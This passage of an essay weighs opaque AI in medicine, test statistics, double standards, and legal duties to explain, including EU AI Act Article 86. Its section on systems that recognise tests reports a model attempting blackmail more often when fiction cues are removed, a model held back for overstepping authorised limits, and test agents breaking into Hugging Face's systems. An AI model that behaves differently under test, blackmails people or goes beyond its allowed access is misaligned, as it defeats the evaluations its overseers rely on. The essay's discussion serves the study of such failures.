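The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. A careful trial can show that a treatment helps without showing why.

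London thinks medical theories are often less trustworthy than trial results. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was usually some theory of why they should work. London concludes that doctors should use the more accurate of two programs, even if they can explain only the less accurate one, provided someone has tested it on the exact task they will use it for.

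This condition matters in one of his examples, a network that estimated which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the estimates to decide who could go home might have sent away asthma patients who needed intensive care.

London says that the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. But the example counts somewhat against him, because people recognized the danger by seeing how asthma affected the score. Doctors could have discovered this effect by changing the asthma entry in some test records, but only if they had thought to check asthma.

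A company can also replace a program overnight, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same substance as the tablets in the trials. London proposes comparing the program with ordinary care in a trial, then continuing to check it as conditions change. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a convincing case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This seems reasonable, since a doctor who receives a warning can still examine the patient.

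### What 3,000 successful tests can show

Suppose the hospital tests its program on 3,000 patients, chosen independently of one another, and finds no dangerous mistake. If the program's true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of such a perfect result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A program that failed more than about 0.1 percent of the time would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below that limit. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit.

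A rate of 0.1 percent may be acceptable for one hospital, but popular AI systems can have millions of uses a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The tests can't rule out failure rates as high as these limits, but the true rates may be far lower. The limits are therefore not predictions of how many failures will happen.

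The calculation also requires independent tests. If the 3,000 patient records are slightly altered copies of 30 patients' records, the tests may provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, and the upper limit would be almost 10 percent.

Finally, the program's use has to resemble the tests. Suppose the hospital tested the program only on adults, but 1 percent of the ten million uses involve children, and the program fails in half of those. That makes 50,000 failures, five times the number in the table, even though the table's arithmetic is correct.

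### Systems that can recognize a test

Engineers can check whether the patients in the tests differ in age from those in the wards. A system that behaves differently because it is being tested is harder to correct for. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more good results. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

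An AI model can develop a similar sensitivity without anyone programming it. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, which by the same calculation would put its rate of attempts below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the rate rose to about 7 percent when Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns that marked the scenario as fictional.

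Removing patterns is an unnatural change, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of what the model would do in a real office. But the experiment suggests that the first 180 runs were evidence only about situations the model treats as tests, so running the same scenario another 3,000 times would not have helped.

Developers can make tests more realistic, though more capable models may detect subtler signs that they are being tested. Developers can also monitor a model after release, but this may be too late if the failure they fear is rare and severe. Even partial interpretability can help, as it did in the blackmail scenario.

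A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI did not need to explain these failures to justify holding the model back, because a model that oversteps its limits when it might notice it is being tested gives little reason to expect better behavior elsewhere.

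Other agents had already gone far outside their task in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their cyber skills. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Developers can't assume that tests of such agents are harmless, or that the scores measure how the agents would do the same task in ordinary use.

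### Do people ask more of machines than of doctors?

Human experts can be hard to explain too. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

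1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So this concern is a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people overestimate how well they understand one another. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who found that people demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. The researchers think people do so because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. For example, a patient may feel sure she knows why her doctor chose a treatment when she is only guessing.

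Hill rejects the argument, and its second step does look weak. Even if doctors and programs are equally opaque now, it may be much easier to learn more about the programs. A hospital can change one fact in a patient's record and rerun the program as often as it likes, whereas a doctor who has already seen the patient can't assess the case afresh. The lack of such a check on doctors would be an odd reason to give it up for programs.

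Another reply, close to Schliesser's, is that people know far more about how humans fail than about how neural networks fail. Hospital managers know that doctors make more mistakes when tired and overlook things they don't expect, so they can limit shifts and arrange second opinions. A network may misread a scan because of a change that no human eye can detect, and safeguards against fatigue don't address that kind of error.

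Their mistakes also spread differently. If one doctor misjudges a patient, a doctor at another hospital may well judge her correctly, because doctors have different blind spots. But if 500 hospitals use the same program, it will probably make the same mistake about her at all of them.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for two kinds of situations. The reply about human failures also supports a double standard, though perhaps only for a time. People learned how doctors fail largely by observing what happened to patients, without seeing into doctors' minds. They could learn about a program's failures the same way if companies left it unchanged for long enough.

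### When to leave an opaque system switched off

The doctor on duty cannot decide from a failure rate alone whether to use the program tonight. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026), Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue that people with good judgment can use opaque systems responsibly. They think most of what they say about soldiers applies to medicine too. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can tell from small signs what the animal is about to do. They value rules, tests and technical explanations, but think these are of little use to people with poor judgment.

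Their rule is to leave an opaque system switched off unless there is a good reason to use it. They treat judgment as a limited resource that stress and tiredness use up and rest restores. If someone expects to run out of judgment before she has made all her important decisions, she should first look for a more predictable system or a colleague who can help. If she finds neither, she may hand part of the work to the opaque system. For example, a commander who can cope with one attack but not two might let such a system intercept incoming missiles while she makes the other decisions herself.

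By this rule, a night doctor with 12 patients should decide for herself whom to see first, but one with 60 patients and no help may let the program suggest an order.

Wood and Rebera add a way to check such decisions afterwards, using an imagined meter that runs from 100, for full capacity to judge, down to 0. Someone who has delegated work to an opaque system should be close to 0 at the end of the day, because otherwise she delegated too much or too early. This seems like bad advice. A doctor who is close to 0 near the end of a night shift has no capacity left for a last-minute emergency. She may also be too tired to notice how tired she is. Wood and Rebera partly answer this second worry by asking superiors to take the decision away from people who are unfit to make it.

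The rule also conflicts with the comparison to animal handlers. A handler knows her dog because she works with it every day, but under the rule, people should use opaque systems as little as possible. They could get to know a system in training exercises, but the exercises would have to resemble real use, as tests must. To a reliabilist, a trained intuition is another process that may or may not be reliable, so the hospital should record how often the doctor's hunches about the program turn out to be right.

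Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, also starts from virtue ethics, which puts a person's character at the center of morality, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Khalili argues that opaque systems suit users who don't care about the reasons for decisions, because insisting on reasons first keeps the system from doing its job. Using such systems for morally important decisions therefore encourages people to stop asking for reasons, and those who stop lose some of their practical wisdom.

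Whether this happens is partly a question for psychologists, and it probably depends on how people use the system. A doctor who treats a warning as a reason to examine the patient is still looking for reasons, but an official who copies scores into a form is not. Khalili expects users to understand what using the system means for people's lives, but not the computation, just as drivers don't have to understand their cars. One of Khalili's examples is a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting university teachers. Applicants need to know the criteria to judge whether the process is fair.

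### What people in power have to explain

The applicants could reasonably ask for the criteria even if the ministry's program chose well. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) bases the duty to explain on power. People who use a computational system to govern others, for example to decide who gets a visa or who stays in jail before trial, must do more than make good decisions. They must also follow proper rules and have the right to decide, and the people they govern must be able to find out whether they do. Lazar calls this last condition the publicity requirement.

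Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people it picks, and keeps no record. One of the constables orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town did choose her, but she can't show it, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give her authority over you.

In his view, officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. The person may have nothing to complain about if the decision was right, but other citizens can still object to the way officials made it. Officials don't have to explain every decision in advance, but a reasonably competent citizen must be able to get an explanation. If publishing an explanation would help people cheat or reveal military plans, officials can give it to elected representatives in private.

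Lazar wants to know which rules a system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, and who is responsible for it, but not how a network's layers work. He thinks this demand also answers Zerilli and colleagues, because human officials can meet it without revealing what went on in their heads.

One of Lazar's examples is Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system averaged people's incomes and told thousands of them to pay back welfare benefits. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging over the year's 26 two-week periods makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each, including those in which she earned nothing. According to Lazar, the government had no right to apply this rule. People could discover the problem without interpreting a neural network.

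London's argument suggests that reliability might sometimes make an explanation unnecessary, since most patients would choose a more effective treatment that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Doctors can measure how well a treatment works, patients usually have good reason to trust them, and both want the patient to recover. Often none of these conditions holds when officials use a system to govern. If a judge keeps a man in jail because a program predicts that he would be arrested again, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

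Even where people can measure reliability, it can't replace every explanation. A program that averaged incomes all year without an arithmetic mistake would still be applying the wrong rule. Before citizens can accept that a system makes few mistakes, they have to know who tested it and what the testers counted as a mistake. Reliability can make it less important to know how a network computes its output, but it can't show whether officials chose an acceptable rule or had the right to apply it.

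Lazar goes further and says people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Those who judge governments only by their results will disagree, but they need evidence of those results, so they too have reason to demand much of the same information.

Lazar also wants systems to decide for the right reasons, which is a harder problem. He compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a man who follows his horoscope in everything and happens to do well. Officials who use a large network may be unable to give the reasons for its decisions. They can run altered applications to test whether debts affect the output and birthplace does not, but they may miss a factor that nobody thought to alter. Lazar accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees, so by his standards such tests make a system more legitimate, but not fully legitimate. If a short list of rules works as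 well, as Rudin found with COMPAS, his argument gives the courts a strong reason to prefer the rules.

### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the Act applies when three conditions hold:

1. Someone has made a decision on the basis of a system's output.
2. The system is on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list too, but the article excludes them.
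3. The decision has legal effects on a person or affects her to a similar degree, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Other laws can restrict this right, and the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

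Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on July 27 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the list that Article 86 refers to, those duties now apply from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether its date has formally moved too. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people probably won't be able to use it much before then.

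Once the right applies, Ben could ask the bank why it refused him a loan. The bank would have to tell him what part the network played and give the main elements of the decision, but it would not have to show him the network's weights. The article does not specify how the bank should identify those elements. If the bank relied on the analyst's three rules, it would give Ben a false reason, which can hardly count as a meaningful explanation. It therefore ought to test its answer on altered applications before giving it to Ben, though he would have no easy way of knowing whether it had.

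This right is narrower than the duty Lazar describes, because only the person affected can use it. Dara could ask about her own refusal, but a journalist who suspected that the bank refuses all newcomers could not use Article 86 to find out. The hospital's patients probably could not use it either, since the Act mostly deals with medical devices under a separate list. But where the article applies, it makes no exception for accurate systems, so the bank must answer Ben even though its network is right about 99 percent of its customers.
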